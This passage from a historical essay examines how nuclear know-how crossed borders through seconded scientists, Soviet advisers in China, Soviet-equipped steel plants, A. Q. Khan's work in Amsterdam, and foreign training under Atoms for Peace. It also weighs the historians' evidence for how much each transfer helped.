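The Americans offered the Montreal laboratory very little in return. Under the policy of December 1942, it could get enough heavy water for its experiments from a Canadian plant the United States had paid for, but only if it gave all its results to American engineers. Its staff could not see the designs of American plants or visit the finished ones. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, a summary of a thesis on the French scientists, describes how the break in cooperation cut them off from Enrico Fermi's work in Chicago, where the first self-sustaining chain reaction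 had just taken place. Halban had visited American laboratories without realising how large the American effort was. He lost his last chance to build the first heavy-water reactor when Fermi decided to build one himself.

Goldschmidt was luckier because he had worked with the plutonium chemists in Chicago for some months in 1942, before the restrictions. Groves could keep him out of American laboratories afterwards but could do nothing about what he had already learned.

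The Quebec Agreement only partly eased the restrictions on Montreal, and Wellerstein says that Groves more or less cut the laboratory off from American information. In 1944 the British physicist John Cockcroft replaced Halban as its director. The restrictions slowed the team, but it still learned how to build a reactor and built a small heavy-water one at Chalk River. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Manhattan Project*, this reactor started up on 5 September 1945 and was the first to operate outside the United States.

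By then the dispute was about whether the French scientists could go home. They had kept in touch with former colleagues in Algiers and, through them, with Joliot-Curie, who had stayed in Paris throughout the occupation. Late in 1944, after Paris was liberated, Halban went there with British permission and talked to him. Groves recalled in his memoir that he had agents question Halban closely when Halban returned to London. Isegoria reprinted the passage as *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion*. The title is Groves's complaint that the scientists' knowledge had given France more leverage than its early patents deserved. American officials considered interning the French scientists.

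Britain could not easily side with Groves because it had made its arrangements with the French scientists before it promised at Quebec not to inform third parties without American consent. Turchetti notes that Bush already resented the British for setting up the Montreal project separately with Canada and the Free French.

Four of the five went home soon after the war and joined the atomic energy commission that France founded in October 1945, with Joliot-Curie as its scientific head. Auger was one of its first commissioners. Kowarski, who had led the construction of the reactor at Chalk River, directed the construction of France's first reactor, which started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt and Guéron took charge of chemistry, and in 1949 Goldschmidt's group separated the first French plutonium. Halban stayed in England until 1954, when, according to the Nuclear Museum, the French prime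 minister invited him to direct the construction of the commission's laboratory at Saclay.

The French case shows more clearly than the British one that scientists took know-how home, because Kowarski led similar projects in Canada and France about three years apart. It is still hard to say how much time France saved, because Joliot-Curie's team had been working towards a heavy-water reactor before the war, and Kowarski had left in 1940 with some of the knowledge he brought back in 1945. France did not test an atomic bomb until 1960.

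### How the exchange ended in 1946 and resumed in 1958

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. The promise depended heavily on the two men who made it. Bush complained that month, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), that Roosevelt had discussed British relations without consulting his advisers and had done almost the same at the time of the Quebec conference. After Roosevelt died the following April, American officials could not find an authenticated text of the Hyde Park agreement, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

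In 1945 the British ambassador told the Combined Policy Committee, which the Quebec Agreement had set up, that Britain would found a research establishment for all aspects of atomic energy (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*). A few months later Congress began work on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also known as the McMahon Act, which banned the transfer of information about processes such as the production of material for bombs to any other country, including Britain.

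The main argument in Washington was over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and Britain was a side issue. The Quebec Agreement was still secret, so most members of Congress voted without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. Spying probably mattered more to them. A Soviet embassy clerk who defected in Canada had exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, as a spy, and the case became public while Congress was debating the atomic energy bill.

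Lee discusses a recent argument that the Act changed less than historians once thought, because the Americans had been moving towards a monopoly since they realised a bomb was feasible. The record of Hanford and Montreal supports this, but closing Los Alamos to British staff was a real change brought by the Act. The Act did not persuade Britain to give up. Shortly before it passed, Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the American ambassador that Britain would build its own plants if it became law. Some people in Britain later thought the exclusion had been useful because it forced the country to develop its own capability.

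Some American officials still seemed surprised that Britain was developing atomic weapons. In 1948 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, raised the alarm at his "discovery" of the work. Bush, in *British Plutonium Production*, advised the Secretary of Defense that Britain had not broken the arrangements the two governments had made that January. Bush had helped devise the 1942 policy and had no obvious reason to be lenient.

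Congress loosened the law as Britain's programme advanced. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, and in 1954 Congress allowed more cooperation with countries that had made significant advances in nuclear research, which led to a limited agreement in 1955. A further amendment in 1958 permitted the exchange of weapon designs, but only with an ally that had made substantial progress on weapons by itself. Britain qualified, having tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, and the two governments signed an agreement that July. Lee argues that British leaders had pursued an independent bomb partly to regain American cooperation, and that the strategy worked.

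### How much the fear of spillover explains

The Americans' low opinion of British help made refusal easier, but it does not fully explain why they refused. A host that expects little from a visitor may still admit one if it has nothing to lose. The committee of December 1942 was even prepared to lose help that it considered useful.

The United States did fear commercial rivalry, but that fear seems too weak to explain the whole policy. The American plants stayed closed to British staff even after Churchill gave up Britain's commercial claims at Quebec. This was partly because Britain was building no plants during the war and so had little need for the information. That reason explains less after 1945, when Britain was planning to build plants and the United States still refused to help.

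The Americans had more reason for secrecy towards other countries than they knew at first. In September 1942 Britain had signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to exchange information on weapons, including future ones. Turchetti shows that Britain had to give a reason for refusing a Soviet request, which might have meant revealing its secret agreement with the United States. British ministers spent much of 1943 and 1944 trying to resolve this problem. American officials complained that nobody had told them about the Soviet agreement. The French scientists posed a similar problem, because knowledge that the United States shared with Britain could reach Paris without Britain deciding to send it there.

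However, restricting staff by nationality was a poor defence against spies. Fuchs got into Los Alamos as a member of the British mission, and Nunn May was British. Wellerstein takes Fuchs's case as proof that Conant was right to worry about secrecy.

In September 1944 Bush and Conant advised Stimson to support free international exchange of scientific information as a way of making atomic weapons less dangerous, so they do not seem to have wanted a permanent monopoly. Their earlier caution may have been mostly about wartime secrecy and a suspicion that Britain was using the war to gain an advantage after it. Groves and Congress were less willing to share.

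Fear of spillover therefore probably explains only part of the break in 1942–43, when the Americans could also truthfully say that Britain had no wartime use for much of the information it wanted. It explains more of what stayed closed after the Quebec Agreement, and it was the main reason for trying to keep the French from going home. The 1958 law is the best evidence that this fear also caused much of the post-war refusal to share information, because the law offered weapon designs only to an ally that could already make weapons and so had less to gain. But the Soviet Union had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs by then, and Lee reports that the Americans also hoped for some control over how Britain used its weapons. Either might have led the Americans to resume the exchange even if their fears about British know-how had not changed.

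## Soviet help to China: physicists at Dubna and engineers in steel plants

For a few years the Soviet Union was more generous to its main ally, China, than the United States was to its closest ally, which it refused after 1946 to tell how to make a bomb. During the 1950s the Soviet Union took Chinese physicists into a joint laboratory, sent thousands of specialists to work in China and promised to help China make nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1960 it called the specialists home within weeks. Some Chinese projects were finished by then, some were half finished and some had barely begun, which makes it possible to estimate how much the Soviet teaching helped.

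### The alliance and its end

China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950, a few months after the Communists took power in China. Stalin offered China the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons but would not help it make its own. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, was more willing. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, a study of Chinese and Russian archives, Shen and Xia (2012) argue that this was mainly because he wanted Mao Zedong's support in two leadership struggles, and each time he offered China more. In 1954 and 1955 he offered a research reactor, a cyclotron and training, all for peaceful use. In October 1957, after Mao had endorsed his victory over rivals in the Soviet leadership, Khrushchev agreed to help China build a bomb by supplying industrial equipment, specialists and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints.

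China planned from the beginning to use Soviet civilian nuclear aid for weapons. Its leaders approved a weapons programme on 15 January 1955, two days before the Soviet government publicly offered its allies help with peaceful atomic energy. At the meeting where they approved it, Mao said that China could succeed even without Soviet help.

Relations worsened in 1958. China shelled an island held by the government in Taiwan without consulting Moscow, then stalled when the Soviets asked to examine an unexploded American missile that had landed on Chinese territory. Khrushchev came to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it was withholding the teaching model to avoid disturbing talks with the Americans and British on a nuclear test ban. Moscow ordered a general recall of its specialists in July 1960, and the last of those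 in the nuclear programme had left by 23 August. China, which had code-named its bomb project 596 after the year and month of the Soviet letter, tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

### Open physics at Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), at Dubna near Moscow, was more fully a joint laboratory than Los Alamos. Eleven socialist states founded it on 26 March 1956. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China 20 per cent, and under the rules every member was to receive the research results.

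China's contribution to the Dubna institute was a large commitment for Chinese science. In *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, the historian Zuoyue Wang (2010) gives a figure of about 15 million yuan, which could be either China's contribution or the institute's whole operating cost. If it was the operating cost, China paid about 3 million yuan, slightly more than its main nuclear physics institute at home spent in 1957.

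In return, Chinese physicists could use machines that China did not have. Dubna's first accelerator, the largest of its kind in the world, gave particles energies of up to 680 million electron volts. The cyclotron that Soviet engineers were helping to build near Beijing was designed for 25 million at most.

By the end of 1957 the institute had 104 foreign specialists from all its member states, according to *JINR issues results* (2025), an article in its own newspaper. The Chinese group was therefore smaller than 104 then, although more people must have passed through it before China left. Its members were secondees in the full sense, because their government sent them, helped pay for the laboratory and expected them back. But Dubna did open research in particle physics, so they did not learn the work there that the weapons programme would later need from them.

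Wang Ganchang, the most senior of them, had taken his doctorate in Berlin under the physicist Lise Meitner and had been deputy director of the institute in Beijing since 1952. At Dubna he ran the section that worked with bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave trails that a camera can record. JINR's *Remembering Founders* (2022) describes how his group searched more than 40,000 photographs and found the antisigma-minus hyperon, a short-lived antiparticle that nobody had seen before. In 1959 the member states' representatives elected him vice-director.

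Zhou Guangzhao, a theorist who later became president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also worked at Dubna. He praised its "frequently unrestrained discussions and debates" and how quickly it took in results from the rest of the world. *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)* (Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov, 2021) lists among the main Chinese achievements there a proof about the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Neither this proof nor the new particle was of any use in building a bomb.

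Both men joined the weapons programme after they went home. JINR dates Wang Ganchang's departure from Dubna to 22 December 1960, but Shen and Xia date it to February of that year. If the February date is right, he left before the Soviet recall. The December date would make it easier to see his return as a response to it.

China remained a member of the institute at Dubna until 1965. Its physicists stayed there for about five years after the Soviet Union withdrew its own specialists from China, although political tension hampered their work after the split. Soviet officials may have thought the physics harmless, or they may not have wanted to expel a member that paid a fifth of the costs.

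### Did Dubna help China build the bomb?

Liu and colleagues argue that work at Dubna turned Chinese scientists into "a new force in China's nuclear industry" and strengthened the country's weapons work. Shen and Xia go further, saying that Dubna largely supplied the theory and the people the weapons programme relied on. But MacKenzie and Spinardi, who think weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, found that no Chinese designer had previously worked in a successful weapons programme.

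These claims are compatible if physicists learned general research skills at Dubna but not weapons know-how. A physicist who spends months deciding whether one track in 40,000 photographs is real learns something about judging evidence. He may also have learned to organise a large group around an expensive machine, or to find the weak step in a colleague's calculation. These skills are useful on a bomb project, but he could not learn at Dubna how an experienced design team decides that a weapon will work, because nobody there was designing one. In this respect the Chinese secondees brought home less than the British scientists who returned from Los Alamos, several of whom had worked on the bomb's explosives.

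China also had other sources of general research skill. Zuoyue Wang cites an estimate that 2,000 scientists returned from abroad between 1949 and 1956. Those who joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a quarter of its senior research posts. Deng Jiaxian, who had a doctorate from Purdue University in Indiana, took charge of technical preparations at the new Nuclear Weapons Institute. Peng Huanwu, who had studied under Max Born in Edinburgh, moved to the bomb project full-time after the Soviet withdrawal, as did Wang Ganchang. Wang Ganchang had been running research in China for years before Dubna existed, so he would probably have been an obvious choice anyway.

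Most of the programme's staff trained in China. A Soviet team under the physicist Evgeny Vorobyev taught at the Beijing institute from May 1957 to November 1959, and Shen and Xia report that the number of nuclear physicists there grew from about 60 to 6,000 in that time. The 6,000 probably includes all the institute's employees, since Zuoyue Wang counts only 550 scientific staff at the end of 1957. Over the next several years, more than a thousand scientists and technicians moved from the institute to the Nuclear Weapons Institute. Even if everyone who had been to Dubna had joined them, the Dubna group would have been a small part of the workforce, though it included some of the workforce's leaders.

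Shen and Xia's claim therefore seems too strong, at least for Dubna alone. The laboratory probably did most for younger physicists who had no foreign doctorate and could not have worked on a large accelerator at home. The benefit is less clear for Wang Ganchang, because his secondment kept him away from Beijing while his institute was growing quickly and needed senior researchers. It had only about 20 in 1957. A firmer estimate would require comparing the returnees with equally able colleagues who stayed in China.

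### What the Soviet advisers kept back

Knowledge about weapons reached China through the Soviet specialists who went there. In 1958 an official of the Soviet atomic ministry told a group of them to explain to the Chinese how to make an atomic bomb. But their superiors limited them to a 1951 design, and each could lecture only on the part he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share a more advanced design.

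These lectures complicate MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding. No Chinese designer had worked in a successful programme, but some had attended lectures by people who had, and could ask them questions. Lectures are better than documents for learning what written accounts omit, but a poor substitute for working beside the lecturer. The Soviet specialists later said that the Chinese got everything they wanted within the limits set by Moscow and the lecturers' own knowledge, though Shen and Xia's Chinese sources are less positive.

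Advisers in other fields had similar instructions. Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev, who went to China in 1959 to teach soldiers to use missiles, could discuss only equipment that the Soviet Union had already delivered. When he asked whether he could say more, his commander told him not to answer Chinese questions at all, in case he gave away secrets by accident. Other advisers had not been told what was secret. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, some of them therefore fell silent or repeated what the Chinese had already read in the newspapers.

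Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the Chinese programme, thought the Soviet Union wanted to stay well ahead and so offered only its "third line or outdated equipment". His complaint was about relative gains, since a design from 1951 could help China greatly and still leave it years behind. Khrushchev later claimed, "We kept no secrets from them". Shen and Xia call this an exaggeration, noting that the Soviet Union supplied an up-to-date research reactor but held back important technology for enriching uranium.

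The Soviet Union never delivered the teaching model of an atomic bomb. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for the model, said the storeroom was not secure enough, and eventually approved it. By one account, the model had already been kept in guarded railway wagons for about six months, pending an order to send it. A Soviet letter of June 1959 argued that the delay would do no harm because China needed at least two more years to produce the material for a bomb. This was partly an excuse, but the British had also found that a design was of little use before the material was ready.

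When the Soviet Union recalled its experts from China in 1960, it had promised to help build 30 nuclear industry projects there. Nine were complete that September, and nine others had to close because the equipment or materials had not arrived. With the experts gone, Chinese engineers who had not yet mastered a process often had to start again from the beginning.

Even so, China tested a bomb five years and four months after the Soviet letter. Its planners had allowed eight years to have bombs in stock, which comes later than a test, so the programme seems to have gone at least as well as they hoped. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed China but did not stop it. They also think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without its six nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, which ranged from uranium mining to weapons research. If they are right, the factories, equipment and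 training that had already arrived mattered more than the model the Soviet Union withheld. An official at the Soviet embassy in Beijing called the decision to withhold it a "blunder", because it came too late to prevent a Chinese bomb and lost the Soviet Union its remaining influence over the project.

Soviet engineers helped to build a cyclotron at Lanzhou, in north-west China, but left before they had finished teaching the Chinese team. Su and Tian (2021), in *Soviet Aid and the Construction of the Lanzhou Cyclotron*, describe them as experts and the Chinese as their students. Nine of the engineers arrived between September 1959 and March 1960. Moscow soon ordered them home with their technical data, but most put their professional duty to the project first, and the Chinese were able to use technical materials they left behind. Chinese physicists then led the work, completed the machine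 with local engineers in 1963, and soon used it in research on the hydrogen bomb.

In the 1930s a laboratory in Washington needed a Berkeley graduate to get its cyclotron built. The Lanzhou team completed its cyclotron after less than a year of close contact with Soviet engineers, but most of the infrastructure was ready by late 1959 and the Soviet Union had supplied the most important parts. The Soviet engineers were also not physicists, so when they left, China lost their experience of installing and adjusting such machines but kept its knowledge of the physics.

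### Steel plants with and without training

In the nuclear programme, Soviet equipment, documents and teachers arrived together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The evidence from Soviet aid to the steel industry is much better. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 Chinese steel plants over four decades, including some that received Soviet machines without the training that should have come with them.

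The steel plants belonged to the 156 Projects, a programme to copy whole Soviet factories in China. The two governments kept the name although they finally agreed on 139 projects. The programme cost the equivalent of 45 per cent of China's GDP in 1949, and almost half the money went to steel. Each plant was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery and a team of Soviet experts, who would stay about three years. The experts were to teach science and production planning to engineers, quality control and the management of workers to supervisors, and the operation of the machines to technicians.

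When the Soviet Union ended its help in 1960, 98 plants had received both the machines and the training, 91 only the machines, and 115 neither. Giorcelli and Li argue that what a plant received depended mostly on accidents and delays that had little to do with the plant itself. If officials had instead served the most promising plants first, a simple comparison between the groups would be misleading.

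Soviet factories were working beyond capacity to fill Chinese orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment. The experts had to learn to use new machines before they could teach anyone, and then had to wait for translators, who often took longer than expected to learn Chinese. China could not easily move machines or experts to the plants it cared about most, because each set of machinery was made for a copy of a particular Soviet plant, and the experts and translators had prepared for that machinery.

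The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to be copies of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan before it could be shipped. The training team reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. A steel specialist named Clark visited all three plants in the early 1960s. He found good steel and systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same furnace, he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and a lot of scrap. Taiyuan was still using 1930s-style equipment.

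China had started all 304 plants with old domestic equipment while they waited for Soviet help, so the delays also provided a record of each plant before the help arrived. In the five years before the help was due, output in the three groups followed the same trend. The groups were also similar in size, workforce, distance from coal and when they had expected the machines and experts. Giorcelli and Li could therefore compare how much each plant's output changed from its earlier level across the groups.

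| Received by 1960 | Number of plants | Effect on steel output |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and training | 98 | Compared with machines only: 7.9% higher after 2 years, 19.1% after 20 and 48.7% after 40 |
| Machines only | 91 | Compared with neither: no clear gain for 2 years, 12.0% higher after 7, no clear gain after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Output stayed mostly flat |

The machines alone gave plants an advantage that disappeared within about 20 years. Training added roughly 20 per cent to output after 20 years and 50 per cent after 40. Giorcelli and Li found no significant difference in the number of workers or the amount of raw materials used between plants with and without training, so neither explains the higher output.

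### Why the effect of training kept growing

Some of the first gains came from simple methods. Soviet experts taught plant staff to take regular samples of molten iron, which cut the time needed to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two. Workers could then correct a batch while making it, and the plants that received training scrapped less steel. These plants also did more preventive maintenance and lost fewer hours to breakdowns.

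Such methods can explain an early lead, but probably not one that was still growing after 40 years, when most of the people the Soviets had taught must have retired. By the late 1960s a new way of casting steel had made the Soviet machinery obsolete. The plants that had received training were much more likely to adopt it, and they also developed and used a new steelmaking process by themselves. Plants that had received only machines were no quicker to adopt either method than plants that had received nothing. The plants with training had set up research laboratories and schools for technicians, as the Soviet experts had encouraged, and over time they employed more engineers. When China opened to foreign trade after 1978, they were better at choosing Western equipment to complement what they had.

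With PCR, a method of copying DNA, a machine replaced most of the scarce skill within about four years, whereas in the steel plants the skill helped people replace machines that had gone out of date. The training had raised the plants' absorptive capacity, so the 50 per cent measures everything they later did with that capacity as well as the lasting value of Soviet methods from the 1950s. The training also helps to explain why the Soviet Union could not undo its help by withdrawing its experts in 1960. They took the relevant documents with them, but the engineers they had trained stayed.

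The same pattern appears across all the industries in the programme. In 1985, firms that had received both machines and training produced 41.5 per cent more value added (the value of output minus bought-in inputs) than firms that had received only machines. Between 1998 and 2013, they produced 52 per cent more. Firms that had received only machines did no better in either period than firms that had received neither.

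The results may be overstated, because factory managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate their output. Giorcelli and Li reply that they used internal reports that others in the industry had checked, and that customers could compare reported deliveries with what had arrived. Separate records of new technology show the same pattern. It is harder to be sure that the groups were alike at the start, because the 304 plants belonged to only 20 industrial clusters, and a test with so few clusters can easily miss a real difference. Still, the plants' trends before the transfers and examples like the three blast furnaces are strong evidence that luck played a large part in which plants received what.

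Japanese training probably does not explain the results, which hardly changed when Giorcelli and Li left out Manchuria. Thirty of the plants stood on the sites of factories that Japan had built there during its occupation, and some Japanese engineers stayed on to teach Chinese staff. But Chinese officials barred them from operating the new Soviet machines, fearing that they would spy for Japan or the United States. By 1953 the officials had sent most of these experienced teachers home, with little loss because Soviet experts were replacing them.

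No plant received training without machines, so the study cannot show how much know-how would have helped by itself. A secondee whose home programme lacks the right equipment has only know-how, while the plants that gained so much from Soviet teaching already had the furnaces to use it.

The study also measures the value of know-how rather than of secondment, because the teachers travelled to the learners. Soviet experts came to Chinese plants to teach engineers, supervisors and technicians on the machines they would go on using. A secondee goes alone or in a small group to a laboratory where the staff have their own work to do, and may come home to different equipment. But a secondee can watch an experienced organisation at work, which the staff of a new Chinese plant could not do. To produce a similar effect at home, returnees would have to do most of the teaching themselves. The Soviet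 plans had allowed a team of experts about three years in each plant for that job.

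## Foreign nuclear training and national weapons programmes

The Soviet Union meant China to learn from its engineers, but in the best-known later case of nuclear know-how crossing a border, the owners did not intend to share it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam between 1972 and 1975 for FDO, an engineering firm. FDO was developing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, for the Dutch side of Urenco, an enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany jointly owned. By the end of the decade Khan was directing a secret project to build a centrifuge enrichment plant in Pakistan.

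### What Khan took from Amsterdam

Khan was a subcontractor's employee, not a secondee. Pakistan had not lent him to anyone and had no share in the partnership, whose founding treaty the three governments signed in March 1970, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. A British MP who wanted the Dutch authorities to take the blame said in Parliament that Khan "was never employed by Urenco" (Hansard, 1979). The partners therefore lost their secrets through someone who would not have appeared on any list of official visitors.

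Dutch officials concluded in July 1979 that Khan had been able to collect everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Kernenergie in Nederland (2004), a Dutch website on nuclear power, quotes their secret report, which adds that he might have seen drawings of the newest model. The version sent to parliament in 1980 omitted that model, and Kernenergie in Nederland calls this version more than reticent about the knowledge and skill he could have taken home. The ministries published the original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), only in December 2005.

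The officials were describing what Khan had the chance to learn, and he may have learned less. But the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel reports that experts have since noticed that parts of a Pakistani centrifuge resemble the newest Dutch design of his time. People had already assumed that he stole the designs of three other models.

A. Q. Khan kept his Dutch contacts after he left the Netherlands. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* lists the papers attached to the Dutch inquiry, which include his letters to former colleagues and a summary of later deals between FDO, his former employer, and Pakistan. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, Dutch prosecutors decided in May 2004, nearly thirty years after Khan left, to charge Henk Slebos, a businessman who had supplied him.

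Besides the documents, Khan had about three years' experience at a firm that worked out how to manufacture the centrifuges, and he knew which companies could make which parts. He could not have learned all this from the drawings alone.

Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon took over its centrifuge work. The plant was producing uranium suitable for weapons by the early or mid-1980s, and Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998. The best available benchmark for how long Pakistan took to produce this uranium is an early American study summarised by the National Security Archive. It estimated that the centrifuge route would take about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for an intermediate one such as Brazil, and eight for a non-industrial one such as Egypt, which would also need an advanced country's help. Pakistan took roughly as long as the study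 estimated for intermediate and non-industrial countries. Khan may therefore have mattered mostly because he provided the foreign help that a country like Pakistan would otherwise have lacked, but the evidence is weak because it compares Pakistan with a forecast rather than with a similar programme without him.

It is impossible to tell from A. Q. Khan's case how much his tacit knowledge contributed, because he brought Pakistan drawings and suppliers as well as experience. Other Pakistanis had also trained abroad, including the chairman of the country's atomic energy commission. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan the blueprints of a bomb in 1982, with enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks this hardly sped Pakistan up, because its scientists still had to learn how to build the bomb.

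### Machines without the people who understood them

In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Dennis reports that Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but doubts that anyone there could have used it. Libya had already bought advanced conventional arms that its own forces could not operate.

Iran had far better engineers. According to Carrigan, it had all the materials it needed and plenty of information about building centrifuges, yet a significant number of its early machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the failures to a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts. Anybody from a working centrifuge factory would probably have corrected it on the first day. Like the British laser builders, Iran lacked relational knowledge.

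Iran lost some machines and probably a few weeks to the lapse, which is a small part of its delay. Gaurav Kampani, a reviewer in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), notes that Iran had by then been struggling with enrichment for nearly 25 years. An experienced returnee would have saved it from many such mistakes, but it would take hundreds of them to explain a delay that long.

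Urenco later protected its centrifuge technology by letting others use the machines without learning how to make them. Enrichment plants in New Mexico and southern France run its type of centrifuge on what the industry calls a "black box" basis. A separate manufacturing company builds and installs the machines, and plant staff operate them without receiving the designs or learning how to make the parts. The hosts get enriched uranium and experience of running a plant, while the know-how that Khan took stays with the manufacturer. This arrangement suits a finished machine better than a research laboratory, where staff have to understand a machine to improve it.

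The theft embarrassed the Dutch but did not break up the partnership. A questioner in Parliament complained that the Dutch had known of the security breaches for four years before telling Britain (Hansard, 1980). Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that she had raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister in December 1979, and that he had assured her the Dutch were doing everything possible to prevent a repetition (Hansard, 1979).

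### Countries that sent their own people abroad

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills to states that wanted a bomb, and paid many of them to work on peaceful projects. Carrigan argues that the officials focused on the wrong risk. Scientists did leave for the West, but the feared exodus to other states never happened. States that built nuclear weapons, or got a long way towards them, relied almost entirely on their own citizens and rarely recruited foreigners for important work. Early in their programmes, they sent some of these citizens to foreign laboratories to learn particular skills, often under the heading of civil nuclear power, and then brought them home. As recently as 2003, hundreds of Iranians were training at Russian reactor sites.

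South Africa is Carrigan's main example. In the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory but had never run a nuclear programme. Five heads of its laboratories trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory near Chicago, and one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Waldo Stumpf, who also later headed the Board, told Carrigan that it had sent him to Karlsruhe to work on an advanced German reactor. These men were secondees in nearly every respect. Most of what they learned abroad, however, concerned peaceful technology. South Africa built its weapons at home and dismantled them in the early 1990s.

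The pattern also fits Britain after Los Alamos, Kowarski's return to France and, more loosely, the Chinese physicists who had worked at Dubna. But the rule against foreigners has some large exceptions. Refugees and British visitors held important posts in the Manhattan Project, and Soviet specialists lectured in China. Iran apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers to make a specialised component. Dennis takes this case from a 2011 report by UN inspectors, which appeared four years after Carrigan wrote.

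Carrigan starts from countries that built bombs or came close and finds that they had trained people abroad. A more serious difficulty with this argument is that a great many countries without such ambitions had done the same, so the finding is not strong evidence. Under Atoms for Peace, a programme that began in the mid-1950s, the United States taught civil nuclear technology to thousands of foreigners. Congress later asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), whether this had helped to spread weapons. GAO's *Difficulties In Determining If Nuclear Training Of Foreigners Contributes To Weapons Proliferation* (1979) lists attendance at the three most prominent courses, two at Argonne and one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which together took 784 foreign students between 1955 and 1965. The table gives total attendance from the seven countries that sent the most students, and from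 Israel and South Africa.

| Country | Students on the three courses | Built nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 121 | No |
| India | 73 | Yes |
| Italy | 55 | No |
| Spain | 42 | No |
| West Germany | 41 | No |
| Brazil | 40 | No, though it tried |
| Pakistan | 36 | Yes |
| Israel | 18 | Yes |
| South Africa | 16 | Yes, later dismantled |

Most of the countries that sent the largest groups for foreign training never built a bomb, and South Africa, which did, sent one of the smaller groups. Foreign training was so common that it is a poor predictor of what a country will do next, but it could still help the few that had decided on a weapon. Only 11 of the South Africans attended Argonne's two schools. If the five laboratory heads were among them, nearly half of that group went on to lead a laboratory, though South Africa presumably chose people it already expected to promote.

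In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission traced former students of its courses and was pleased to find many of them running nuclear programmes and research centres in their home countries. The government closed the courses in 1965 because universities were offering similar ones, and the risk of spreading weapons played no part in the decision. By 1979 nobody was routinely keeping records of where former students worked.

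About 13,500 foreigners, not counting people from the Soviet bloc, did research in American laboratories between 1955 and early 1977. They were closer to secondees than the students were. Very few worked on the technologies that matter most for weapons. GAO counted 17 at Argonne who had taken part in unclassified research on enriching uranium or recovering plutonium from used fuel, and Oak Ridge listed 44 people with some exposure to work on plutonium fuel. Laboratory officials thought the visitors mostly arrived with the theory they needed and added little to it. The officials may be right about theory, but countries send people abroad for practical skill. GAO concluded that the effect of this training on the spread of weapons "cannot be accurately estimated", partly because nobody could know what the trainees or their governments intended.

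### Statistical studies of foreign nuclear help

Political scientists have since tried to estimate the effect by comparing many countries over several decades. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), argues that peaceful nuclear aid makes countries more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, particularly when they face security threats. Matthew Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), finds that countries are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they receive a narrower and more dangerous kind of help, such as assistance with enrichment or bomb design. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a conclusion similar to Fuhrmann's about technical aid related to nuclear fuel from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

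This approach avoids Carrigan's difficulty because it includes countries like Japan and Italy, which had help but built no bomb. However, governments that already want a bomb, as China's did in 1955, have good reason to seek civil nuclear aid, so the aid may be a sign of the ambition as well as a cause of success. A researcher can allow for a country's wars and rivals, but a secret decision to build a bomb does not show up in the data until much later, if at all. Suppliers also choose whom to help, and they may prefer countries able to use the aid.

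The studies also count agreements, aid projects and transfers of technology, which combine training with reactors, fuel and equipment. They can support the view that foreign help matters, but they don't show how much of the effect came from knowledge that trainees brought home. The IAEA's fellowships would be a better measure of that. GAO found that eleven countries had hosted 65 fellows between 1958 and 1976 to learn how to recover plutonium from used fuel. In 1977 the IAEA limited fellowships in such subjects to people whose governments would accept international safeguards on the plants that would benefit.

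### Yugoslavia's missing scientists

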